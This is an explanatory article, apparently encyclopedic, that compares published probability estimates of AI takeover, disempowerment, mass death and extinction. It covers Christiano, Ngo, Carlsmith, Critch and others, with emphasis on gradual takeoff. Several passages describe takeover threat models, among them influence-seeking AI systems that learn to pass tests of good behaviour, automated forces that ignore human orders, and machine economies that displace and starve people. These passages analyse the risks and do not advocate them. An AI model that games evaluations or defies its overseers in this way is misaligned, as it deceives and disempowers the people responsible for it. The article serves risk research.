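# Published probability estimates that most humans die after a gradual AI takeoff

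## What is being estimated: takeover, disempowerment, mass death and extinction

Some AI researchers and forecasters have published probabilities that advanced AI will end in disaster for humanity. Many of them work on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They worry that a misaligned system, one with other aims, could become capable enough to take power from people. Some also worry about armies or terrorists using AI that obeys them. Each published number is a credence, a measure of how strongly a person or group believes a claim. These credences are not based on a record of past cases, because AI far beyond human ability in every field has not existed yet.

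People often quote these estimates as the chance of "doom", which can mean that AI systems rule the world, that humans can no longer steer their own future, that most people have died, or that everyone has. We need to separate these events to find out how likely most people are to die, and how likely that is if AI improves over years rather than days.

### Four outcomes

In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human aims gain effectively all power. Human disempowerment is broader and means that humans permanently lose control of their future, either through a takeover or by gradually handing over their influence. Mass death means more than half of living humans die, and extinction means no humans remain. Existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, which can happen with everyone still alive.

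Extinction always involves mass death, and a lasting takeover always involves disempowerment. Beyond that the outcomes come apart easily.

AIs could take over without causing mass death if keeping people alive took few resources. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that an AI whose factories boiled the oceans could still house people in shelters. He thinks keeping them alive would probably delay its industrial growth by less than a month. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reasons similarly in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He puts the chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, although it does so in one of the scenario's two endings.

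Mass death could occur without an AI takeover. For example, one side in a war could use AI to design a pathogen that kills five billion of the world's eight billion people. The AI would have followed orders throughout, and the survivors would still govern themselves.

Disempowerment can also happen without a seizure of power or any deaths. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scenario, called relative disempowerment. As AI does more of the work, workers' share of national income, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, drifts towards zero. People live on investments, government transfers or a basic income, and may live well. But AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions, until nearly all economic activity serves AI operations and humans cannot redirect it. The paper also describes a harsher scenario, absolute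 disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food, and which could end in extinction.

Whether relative disempowerment is also a takeover depends on how takeover is defined. Greenblatt's definition excludes power that AIs acquire by trading with humans, provided the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. Without that exclusion, a peaceful sale of the whole economy to AIs with alien aims would count as a takeover. Two people who expect the same future could therefore report different takeover probabilities.

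The Redwood Research notes count a person as dead if an AI rewires their brain against their will so that they become somebody very different, but as alive if they agree to become a digital copy. The notes define extinction as every human being dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.

### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI with roughly human abilities to far more capable AI. A gradual takeoff lasts years and has large economic effects along the way. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for a gradual, or "slow", takeoff, which Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in a study of economic history for the research group AI Impacts. World output must double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

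Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The International Monetary Fund expects world growth of 3.1% in 2026, after 3.5% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At 3.1%, output takes about 23 years to double. So the test hasn't been settled yet, and even a "slow" takeoff would need growth at roughly six times the present rate.

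The word "slow" has misled many readers. Raemon, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, complains in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that people hear a claim about dates when the claim is about smoothness. A smooth takeoff could well finish earlier than an abrupt one, since AI would start helping to build better AI sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older usage adds to the confusion, because he reserved "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries and called one of months or years "moderate". Many of Christiano's slow takeoffs would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

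In a sudden takeoff, the four-year doubling never comes first. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime defender of this view, said he expected growth to stay near 5% a year until everyone falls dead within seconds. He argued that an AI with 95% of the decisive technology might have almost none of the impact, much as chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but build no spacecraft. He also thought regulation would keep weaker systems from transforming the economy. Christiano replied that a slightly worse AI would come before an incredibly capable one and would already change the world enormously. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gives a sudden takeoff about one chance in three.

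Historical evidence slightly favors Christiano's view. Kokotajlo looked for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC and both based on thin data. One was around the beginning of agriculture. A sudden takeoff would therefore be very unusual, but perhaps not unprecedented.

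The test measures output, which may not rise at the same time as humans lose control. In *AI 2027*, humans pass the point of no return at the end of 2027, robot-staffed factories multiply in 2028 and 2029, and the killing happens in 2030. Growth figures would therefore show the boom only after the outcome was settled. Takeoff speed is also a poor guide to the delay before any deaths. In this scenario, AI becomes superintelligent within months, and people live for two more years.

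### How the probabilities combine

The chance that most people die splits into two parts, according to whether AIs take over:

P(most die) = P(takeover) × P(most die | takeover) + P(no takeover) × P(most die | no takeover)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(most die | takeover) is the conditional probability of mass death if a takeover occurs. Each product gives the chance that two things both happen. *What are the odds?* (2025) applies the same rule to an argument that doom requires all four of humanity's layers of safety to fail. The chance of failure at each layer must be estimated given that the earlier layers have failed. Multiplying four unconditional chances would give the wrong answer if the failures tended to occur together.

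To illustrate the identity with invented numbers, suppose Anna puts the probability of a takeover at 30%, of mass death after a takeover at 50%, and of mass death without one at 5%. Her total probability of mass death is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 18.5%. Quoting her 30% as the chance that most people die would overstate her estimate by more than half. If she raised her probability of mass death after a takeover to 90%, her total would rise to 30.5%, even though her probability of takeover hadn't changed.

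Ben puts the probability of a takeover at only 10%. He thinks mass death is 95% likely if there is a takeover and 10% likely if there isn't one, so his total is 0.095 + 0.09, also 18.5%. You can't tell from the identical totals that Anna mainly fears takeover, while Ben fears human wars nearly as much as takeover.

The identity separates worlds by whether a takeover happens, not by what kills people. If a war kills most of humanity and AIs then take over what remains, the deaths belong in the takeover branch even though no AI caused them. An estimate of deaths *caused by* takeover can therefore be lower than the first product. If relative disempowerment doesn't count as takeover, it belongs in the second branch, along with all the futures that go well. The probability of mass death can be low even when the probability that humans lose control is high.

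### Expected fatalities

Some estimates instead give expected fatalities, the average share of people killed, weighted by the probability of each outcome. This average can differ greatly from the chance that more than half die. In each of the invented cases below, the average is about a third of humanity.

| Possible outcomes | Expected share killed | Chance that over half die | Chance of extinction |
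|---|---|---|---|
| One chance in three that everyone dies, otherwise nobody | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A third of people die in every case | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| A 60% chance that 55% of people die, otherwise nobody | 33% | 60% | 0% |

The expected toll and the probability of mass death are equal when either everyone dies or no one does. If it is certain that a third of people will die, the expected toll is still a third, but the probability of mass death as defined above is zero. In the last row, the probability of mass death is higher than the expected toll because each disaster kills barely enough people to meet the threshold.

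If the chance of a disaster that kills over half of humanity is *q*, the expected share killed must still lie between *q*/2 and (1 + *q*)/2. The lower limit is for the case where such a disaster kills barely half of humanity and nobody dies otherwise. The upper limit is for the case where it kills everyone, and half of humanity dies even if it does not occur. For *q* = 20%, the range is 10% to 60%, which is too wide to be much use without some idea of the outcomes in between.

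In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gives three figures for industrial expansion as a cause of death after a takeover. Industrial expansion here means rapid growth of AI-run industry that could destroy the conditions humans need to live. Expected fatalities are about 30%, the chance that a high fraction of people die is about 25%, and the chance of extinction is 15%. He gets the 30% by adding 15 points for extinction, roughly 7 for worlds where a high fraction die but some survive, and roughly 7 for worlds with smaller death tolls. He does not set "a high fraction" at one half, so even the 25% only approximates a probability of mass death.

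### Comparing two estimates

Before setting one published number beside another, a reader has to check five things:

- The threshold. An estimate may concern the death of everyone, of more than half, or of some smaller share. Forecasting studies often set their own bar for "catastrophe".
- The time window. Ten years and 300 years are both in use. For the events of *AI 2027*, a window that closed in 2029 would contain a loss of control and no mass death.
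- The starting event. The clock may start today, at a takeover, or when AI makes human labour obsolete. In the last case a ten-year window could open in 2030 or in 2060.
- The cause. Some figures count only deaths that AIs bring about on purpose, and others include wars that people fight with new weapons.
- The conditions. A figure may assume that a takeover has happened, that somebody has built powerful AI, or that nobody makes any extra effort to prevent disaster.

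A single estimate can be narrow in several of these ways at once. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* records the safety researcher's very rough guess in 2019 of about 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans". The remaining 10% is narrower than a general probability of doom because it covers only extinction from that one cause. It also assumes no additional intervention by longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future, and sets aside other researchers' views. Shah could consistently assign a considerably higher probability to most people dying.

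Estimates can also be conditional on takeoff speed, but most published figures are not. They average over gradual and sudden takeoffs, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each is, and the forecaster often never states those weights. When the weights are known, the average limits the probability the forecaster can give for mass death after a gradual takeoff. For example, a forecaster might give a sudden takeoff a one-in-three chance, as Christiano does, and mass death an overall probability of 12%, a figure invented here for illustration. Their probability of mass death given a gradual takeoff could then be at most 18% (12% divided by two-thirds), even if mass death happened only in gradual takeoffs. If they thought sudden takeoffs were at least as deadly as gradual ones, the maximum would be 12%, and if they thought sudden takeoffs were exactly twice as deadly, the probability would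 be 9%.

Some forecasters say how long they expect takeoff to last. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from AI that can automate coding to superintelligence is two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. His probabilities therefore give a good deal of weight to takeoffs that last years.

An estimate for a gradual takeoff needs a fresh judgement on each term of the identity, not just a reduction in the overall figure, because a gradual takeoff could lower some terms and raise others. Few forecasters have published such an estimate. Years of warning give people time to notice and correct faults, which should lower the chance of a takeover. But the chance of dying *given* a takeover could rise. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people while seizing power, because they would have more trouble winning otherwise, and a gradual takeoff lengthens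 the period in which AIs are strong enough to try but too weak to win without killing many people. The chance of mass death without a takeover could also rise if people spend those years arming themselves with weapons that AI invents.

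## Personal estimates that separate AI takeover from mass death

Paul Christiano, who proposed the growth test for a gradual takeoff, has published one of the most detailed personal breakdowns of how AI could turn out badly, with separate probabilities for takeover, mass death and lasting damage to humanity's future. He ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. On a podcast in 2023, he put the chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level at 50/50. He also gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported when he became head of AI safety at a US government institute. Some people misread these numbers, so he posted the breakdown on LessWrong in April 2023.

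### Christiano's 2023 breakdown

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He assigned 15 percentage points to takeover by AI systems that humans build, including any takeover before human intellectual work is basically obsolete. He assigned the other 7 points to worlds in which those systems don't take over but build smarter successors that eventually do.

Paul Christiano gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete. He attributed 11 percentage points of this to AI takeover and 9 to other causes, such as terrorism or a more destructive war. Some of the non-takeover deaths would come during a period of rapid change set off by AI, and he wouldn't describe those as deaths "from AI".

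His largest figure was a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the same ten years. This is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments or people driving themselves crazy.

Rearranging his figures gives five outcomes that don't overlap:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
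| AIs take over and most people die because of it | 11% |
| AIs take over and most people survive | 11% (derived) |
| AIs don't take over, but most people die | 9% |
| AIs don't take over and most people survive, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 15% |
| None of these | 54% (derived) |

Christiano therefore thought a ruined future with most people alive (26%) was somewhat more likely than mass death (20%). Quoting his combined 46% as the chance that most people die more than doubles his estimate.

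Christiano did not publish the two conditional probabilities in the identity above, but they can be calculated from his estimates. The probability of mass death is 11% divided by 22%, or 50%, given a takeover, and 9% divided by 78%, or about 12%, without one. On these figures, a takeover makes mass death about four times as likely, yet nearly half of his 20% total comes from worlds without a takeover. Preventing every takeover, with nothing else changed, would lower that total only to about 12%.

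The 50% is probably too low as an estimate of the chance that a takeover *ever* kills most people. Christiano told a commenter that nearly all of his takeover probability fell within ten years of powerful AI, but the killing could come later than the takeover. Another commenter noted that an extra 3% chance of such late deaths would raise the ratio to 64% (14% divided by 22%). The 12% depends on assigning all 9 points to worlds without a takeover. Christiano does the same when he adds them to the 22%, although some of them might belong to worlds with a takeover.

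When readers asked what he meant by "most", he said more than half. He added that the average share of people he expected to be killed was fairly close to this probability, so also about 20%. He gave no separate figure for extinction. When adding up the 46%, he had assumed that mass death from war or terrorism was about as likely as extinction from those causes, but he later said he wasn't sure exactly what he believed about that. His 20% is therefore only an upper limit on extinction within the ten years.

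All these numbers assume that people make a realistic effort to prevent disaster. With no effort to avoid takeover, Christiano put the chance that human-built AI takes over at about 50%, up from 15%. If the neglect continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover was perhaps 80–90% likely. One reader put the chance of a bad outcome at 95% or more if attempts at governance were ineffective, because building powerful AI looked easier than aligning it. Christiano was not persuaded that takeover was such a strong default, but he said that someone confident that the problem was real and hard might reasonably double his takeover probabilities. Doubling the 22% and keeping both derived ratios the same would raise the chance of mass death from 20% to about 28%.

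The breakdown does not separate gradual takeoffs from sudden ones. Given his one-in-three chance of a sudden takeoff, his probability of mass death in a gradual one can be at most 30%. It would be at most 20% if he thought sudden takeoffs were at least as deadly, and 15% if he thought they were twice as deadly. These figures are derived from statements he made at different times. The starting event also matters more in a gradual takeoff. The ten years begin when AI makes human labour obsolete, so a war fought with AI-designed weapons several years earlier might not count.

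### The gradual failure behind the numbers

Christiano's summary was that the world is reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures, which have no "outer feedback loop keeping things on the rails". He didn't elaborate, but he plausibly meant that people who see others dying will try hard to stop it, while people who are slowly losing influence may not notice or agree that anything is wrong.

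Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how that could happen during a gradual takeoff. Machine learning is good at goals that are easy to measure over short periods. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many approaches, but it can't learn by trial and error to help him work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants.

Christiano's "going out with a whimper" scenario doesn't require anyone to die. In it, institutions get better at reaching their measurable targets as AI becomes more capable, but they drift away from what people wanted. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Investors still own shares in thriving companies, but their advisers trick them into thinking their money is changing the world. For a while,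 people fix these problems by choosing better targets. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them to understand, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Many people are getting richer, so even experts disagree about whether things are going badly.

Christiano thinks a more abrupt failure could follow. Training keeps whichever systems perform well, and an influence-seeking system would perform well in order to gain influence. Testing for good behaviour may not help, since such a system can learn to pass the tests. These systems would make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, leaving influence-seeking AIs that people could not get rid of. Christiano expects "lots of obvious destruction" in this version. He also describes bloodless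 versions, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

This explains why Christiano separates takeover from death. The chain of failures is a takeover that could kill a great many people, the ignored order is one that might kill nobody, and the whimper could permanently damage the future without a coup or a massacre. But the essay has no probabilities or death tolls, so we can't tell from it why he later chose 50% for mass death after a takeover. It also contains little that bears on his 9% estimate for deaths without a takeover. War appears in the essay mainly as the shock that starts the automated systems failing.

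In interviews he has connected the gradual scenario to deaths more directly. He told AXRP in 2021 that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they can't go back, because they would have no alternative workforce and the AIs doing nearly everything could stop them. In Fortune (2023), he worried about a society that could no longer function without AI, and a powerful system deciding it no longer had to serve its creators. He did not think the most likely way for people to die was that AI "comes out of the blue and kills everyone".

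In the 2019 essay, Christiano says these problems get worse when progress is faster, but that he is scared even if the transition takes several years. If takeoff is fast enough, he expects much the same problems to arise inside an AI lab instead of across the economy.

### Whether alignment or takeover comes first

One reply to the 2023 post, probably by Richard Ngo, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gives similar probabilities based on a different argument. He asks which will happen first, solving alignment or taking over the world. He sees arguments on each side but thinks alignment is the easier task. Assuming one of the two happens, he gives a 60% chance that alignment comes first and a 40% chance that takeover does. He says the answer may depend heavily on how companies deploy their systems.

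Ngo gives a 10% chance that people misuse AI in an existentially bad way, since AIs will be very good at producing weapons. Finally, he reserves 33% for futures that don't fit any of his categories. He calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risks from uncertainties that nobody can put reliable odds on.

His results are 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a fine outcome and 33% for the unforeseen. He doesn't show the arithmetic, but these steps reproduce it:

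1. Set aside 33%, which leaves 67%.
2. Give a tenth of the remainder, about 7 points, to misuse. That leaves 60 points.
3. Split the 60 points in the ratio 60 to 40. Alignment comes first in 36 points of the total, and takeover in 24.
4. Add takeover and misuse to get 31% for doom.

Ngo thinks many humans would live reasonably good lives in about half of his takeover scenarios, so he puts the chance of everyone dying at 15–20% instead of about 30%. Subtracting half of the 24 percentage points for takeover from the 31% total leaves 19%. That calculation assumes that every misuse catastrophe kills everyone, and his range might extend lower because some would not.

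The 15–20% also excludes any deaths in the 33% of probability he reserved for unforeseen futures. If those futures were as deadly as the ones he considered, the chance of everyone dying would be 22–30%, and if they were deadlier, it would be higher. Reserving this probability is a reasonable way to admit ignorance, but it makes his estimate a lower limit on the chance of extinction, which people could easily miss when comparing it with other estimates.

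Christiano puts the probability of AI takeover at 22% and of most people dying at 20%, while Ngo gives 24% for takeover and 15–20% for everyone dying. Their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Ngo posted his estimates beneath Christiano's, and he guessed that the similarity mostly reflected how uninformative such explicit probabilities are. He described himself as more sceptical than Christiano about existential risks that don't involve a takeover, because he thinks the world is hard to derail without active effort. His 7 percentage points for misuse are close to Christiano's 9 for war and terrorism. They differ more on dystopias, bad commitments and collective madness, to which Christiano gives 15% and Ngo gives no equivalent estimate.

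### Estimates that stop at disempowerment

Many careful estimates never reach the question of who dies. A prominent one is by Joe Carlsmith, who was an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He multiplied the probabilities of six claims, each of which assumes the ones before it:

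- It becomes possible and affordable by 2070 to build highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build it (80%).
- Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
- Some of the deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
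- That loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The last of Carlsmith's six claims, which goes from takeover to existential catastrophe, barely lowers the total because an existential catastrophe needn't involve any deaths. His 5% is therefore close to a takeover estimate and doesn't measure the death toll. Christiano's step from takeover to mass death halves the probability, and applying that 50% to Carlsmith's figure would give about 2.5% for mass death through takeover by 2070. A full estimate would also need to cover wars and other disasters in worlds where people keep control. The six claims don't specify how fast takeoff is.

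Carlsmith was unsure of his original estimate. He gave a range from 0.1% to 40% and said he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that violate his assumptions. About a year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report. Neither estimate includes a separate probability of mass death.

Rohin Shah reviewed Carlsmith's argument in the Alignment Newsletter. Before looking at Carlsmith's probabilities, he filled in his own and got 3%, then revised it to about 4% because he thought he had set one step too low. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but called the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

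Others thought 5% was far too low. Rob Bensinger, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that it meant being 95% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070. He suspected a "multiple stages fallacy", in which people who split an event into many steps may set each step's probability a little too low and may forget that the event could happen even if one of the steps didn't. He also thought people in the field tended to publicize their less alarming numbers. His examples included an early draft of *What failure looks like*, whose wording led journalists to conclude that Christiano considered a sudden or violent takeover relatively unlikely.

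Carlsmith replied that not splitting an argument into steps can hide how many things must go wrong. He doubted that scenarios outside his six claims made up more than about half of the risk. If he is right, the total risk could be up to about 10%. Another commenter noted that good forecasters often split questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

Lifland sided with the critics in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that Carlsmith treats safety as the default and asks what would have to go wrong. Lifland would rather ask what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, since that also requires many things to go right. This seems a fair criticism of an estimate that only covers the period to 2070, because a world that has avoided catastrophe by then could still be in danger. But the criticism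 is about the chance of takeover, so someone could accept it and raise Carlsmith's 5% to 40% without having a view on how many people would die.

### The AI 2027 authors and other recent estimates

eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with helping to start a global conversation about the risk. The scenario's lethal ending doesn't tell us how likely its authors think that outcome is, though, so we have to look at their separate statements.

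In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten listed Lifland's estimate of AI risk as 35%. The list didn't define the outcome, but it gave Christiano 10–20%, which resembles Christiano's estimate for takeovers with many deaths rather than his 46% for a ruined future. In 2026, Lifland gave AXRP a figure of under 50% for misaligned AI killing everyone. Multiplying Lifland's two figures would give an extinction risk below 18%, but he gave them about three years apart, and the 35% may not refer to takeover alone. He may also think AIs are more likely to kill most people than to kill everyone.

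Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, is more pessimistic and has put the chance of disaster at 70%. The website gentic.news describes this as a probability of extinction, but it is a weak source for such an important detail. In 2024 the same figure circulated as his estimate of the chance that AI would destroy *or catastrophically harm* humanity, so it shouldn't be used as an extinction estimate in a comparison without a clearer statement from him.

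Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, has been clearer about the outcome. In September 2026 he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His probability that most people die by 2036 must therefore be above 10% too. Christiano's ten years start when powerful AI arrives, which might not happen for some time, so the two estimates could cover quite different years. Hubinger didn't give a probability of takeover, so we can't work out how deadly he expects one to be.

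Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reportedly said on the podcast *Doom Debates* that the probability of doom was about 12% and that of human extinction by 2050 was 9% or more. Extinction by 2050 thus makes up at least three-quarters of his probability of doom. The corresponding share for Christiano in 2023 was at most 43% (20% divided by 46%), even though it includes outcomes in which most people die, not only extinction. A LessWrong user who thought Buterin's ratio far too high gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050, or about one in six. That user's estimate for doom is five times Buterin's, though their estimates for extinction by 2050 are almost the same.

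Another contributor to the same community expects AI to improve without any jump much larger than the one from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (2022) to GPT-4 (2023). He gives a single-digit percentage chance that AIs suddenly take over and quickly kill everyone. He gives a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment from any cause, especially over very long periods. His is one of the few estimates accompanied by an explicit forecast of gradual progress, but the single-digit figure covers only a sudden takeover, the kind that is least likely if progress is gradual.

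### Christiano's figures in 2026

In September 2026, when he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He wrote that if people permanently lose control of superintelligent AI, "most people could die", but he did not say how likely that was.

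In 2023 he had also given a 15% chance that human-built AI would take over by the time human intellectual work becomes obsolete. He now gives a 15% chance of takeover within three years. Unless he thinks almost all of the danger falls before late 2029, his overall probability of takeover has probably gone up. A LessWrong commenter found his statement starker than his earlier writing, and thought it might have been even starker if he weren't joining the board.

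Christiano's most widely quoted number from that autumn is 50%. In his November Hinton Lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) present in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the 50% as the chance that things "end disastrously" under similar conditions. Christiano had already said 50% in 2023 for human-built AI taking over if nobody tried to prevent it, so this is a much smaller revision than it seems, although rushing and making no effort aren't quite the same condition.

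Christiano has changed his mind more about timing. According to Patel, he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nobody slows down. That estimate covers only whether such a system exists, and the system would still have to attempt an overthrow and succeed.

Christiano hasn't given a new estimate for deaths. Fakti's *Paul Christiano*, a news report on one of the lectures, reports that he said many people could die in a takeover, and that an accident caused by AI could be the most likely cause of death for many people in the room. The most likely cause of death can still be fairly unlikely when there are many possible causes. He also said he had no quantitative model that would give an accurate probability of takeover.

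Applying the 50% ratio from 2023 to Christiano's new 15% would give a 7.5% chance that people lose control within three years and most of them then die. But he may no longer accept that ratio, and the new estimate concerns a very fast takeoff. He worries that once AI can do all AI research, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The danger would then arise mainly inside AI companies, as *What failure looks like* predicted for fast takeoffs. His 2023 breakdown is still the closest he has published to an estimate of mass death in a transition that lasts years.

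## Estimates that gradual economic replacement ends in extinction

Christiano gave most people a good chance of living through the first ten years of powerful AI. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated an 85% chance that AI leads to human extinction in his 2024 post *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He attributed most of that risk to a slow change in the economy that would begin after people had survived the arrival of the first powerful systems. The post explains why he co-founded a medical start-up instead of working full-time with AI companies or governments.

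### Critch's forecast

Critch's forecast concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he expects will eventually be able to do all human labour. He gave it a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029. He described two ways AGI could lead to human extinction. People could lose control of one of the first few AGI systems, or they could survive that stage and gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI as machines took over industry.

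| Outcome | Probability | When most of these outcomes become inevitable | Last deaths in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from losing control of early AGI | 35% | By 2030 (28 of the 35 points) | Before 2040 |
| Extinction from gradual replacement | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 of the 50 points) | 2040 to 2050 |
| Humanity survives | 15% | | |

The 50% is a share of all possible futures, including those in which early AGI has already killed everyone. People survive early AGI in 65% of futures, so if they do survive it, their chance of dying from gradual replacement is 50 divided by 65, or about 77% (derived). Misreading the 50% as this conditional probability would give a total extinction risk of only 67.5%.

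Critch's probability that most people die must be at least 85%, and it could be higher if only a few people survive in some of the remaining futures. Christiano's 2023 figures imply about a 12% chance of mass death if there is no takeover. The two conditional probabilities aren't directly comparable, because Christiano's covers only ten years and he might class a gradual surrender of control as a takeover. But Critch and Christiano clearly disagree, since even Christiano's total for every kind of irreversible failure was 46%.

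The outcomes that Critch dates in his post add up to a 68% chance that everyone is dead by 2050. In a reply to a reader, he put that chance at around 85%. The other 17 percentage points come from outcomes the post doesn't date, and they would also have to happen by 2050 for the higher figure to hold.

The post gives 40% for gradual extinctions that become inevitable in the 2030s, as does the passage that Kulveit and colleagues quoted from it in January 2025, but Critch's reply reproduces the passage with 44%. Both versions describe the figure as 80% of 50%, which is 40%, so the 44% is a mistake that he seems to have corrected only in the post. The 44% would be correct if the total were 55%, so it may come from an earlier draft.

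Critch reached these numbers by judgement and asks readers to treat them as a forecast they can help to change. He supports his dates for AGI by citing more than a decade of private forecasting practice, which other people can't check. Even a good record of predicting when technologies will arrive wouldn't show that he can predict whether one will kill everyone.

### How industry could outgrow people

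Critch calls the second route industrial dehumanization. He divides the economy into two parts. The machine economy contains the industries that machines depend on, such as mining, construction, manufacturing, utilities and freight. The human economy contains industries that serve people but not machines, such as health care, farming, education and entertainment. He classifies industries by whom they serve, so a hospital with only AI staff would still be part of the human economy.

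The process begins when AGI can do all the work in the machine economy. Automated mines then supply automated factories, which build the robots, trucks and power stations that keep the mines running. The loop no longer needs human workers or customers.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a financial version of this threshold. It defines a surplus as the saving generated by capital and artificial labour minus the resources required to maintain the automated system and keep improving it. If the surplus is positive, automation can pay for its own growth without workers' savings. Who receives the income depends on who owns the machines, so people could still become rich even if the economy no longer needed them.

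Critch expects the machine economy to flourish at the human economy's expense, because AGI would make competition much fiercer. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) illustrates this with a story. Robots start to win legal rights in the late 2020s, after many people have befriended them and many robots have argued that they are sentient, as their makers trained them to. In 2030, fleets of robots join the workforce as legal persons with their own earnings. They soon do most of the world's producing and consuming, and they outnumber human voters. Stock markets increasingly reflect trade between robots instead of human prosperity.

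In this scenario, covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food in more and more regions. Fewer people can afford to eat, and some regions fill with pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines. Some people revolt, and the machines kill them as pests. Within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture, most of the remaining humans have died of starvation or other side effects of the machine economy. Critch and Tsimerman classify this outcome as unintentional because nobody involved aimed to kill humans.

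The story makes the route from unemployment to starvation easier to imagine, but Critch and Tsimerman don't say how likely that route is. They also leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, which would be less abrupt. Falling birth rates would be too slow for Critch's timetable, because a child born in 2024 would be only 26 in 2050. For his forecast to come true, something would have to kill billions of people within about two decades of AGI.

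### Successionism and obedient AI

Critch expects 1–10% of people to willingly tolerate this process, gaining power from it until AI replaces them too. He calls their attitude successionism, which means foreseeing that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes and accepting it. Some successionists might think humanity deserves to die. Others might see AI systems as humanity's children, or be willing to sacrifice humanity for an artificial lover or a transhumanist future. Critch also includes people who care more about their own goals or the near future, and compares them to tobacco companies and oil executives.

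The comparison between successionists and oil executives is weaker than it seems. An oil executive can ignore global warming without expecting it to kill him, but a successionist has to accept a disaster that kills everyone, including his family, which even a selfish person would usually have reason to stop.

Critch's evidence for the more committed kind comes from talking to hundreds of colleagues. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. Even 1% is worrying, but this is one person's impression, not a survey. AI developers may also differ from other people, and some who say humanity should make way for AI might change their minds if food ran short.

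A few successionists could be enough if they ran the fastest-growing companies. Critch thinks that people with different motives could form temporary alliances without revealing them. One reader replied that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, the harder problem is getting them to agree that extinction is coming and on what to do about it. AI could help with both, and a gradual process would give them years to use it.

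Successionism is also Critch's main reason for thinking that obedient AI wouldn't save us. If a successionist landowner tells an obedient system to replace his farms with solar panels, it will. Making AI obedient would reduce the 35% risk from early AGI, but more people would then live to face the second danger. If the first risk fell to zero and the second stayed at 77%, Critch's total would fall only from 85% to 77% (derived).

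### The *Gradual Disempowerment* authors and their estimates

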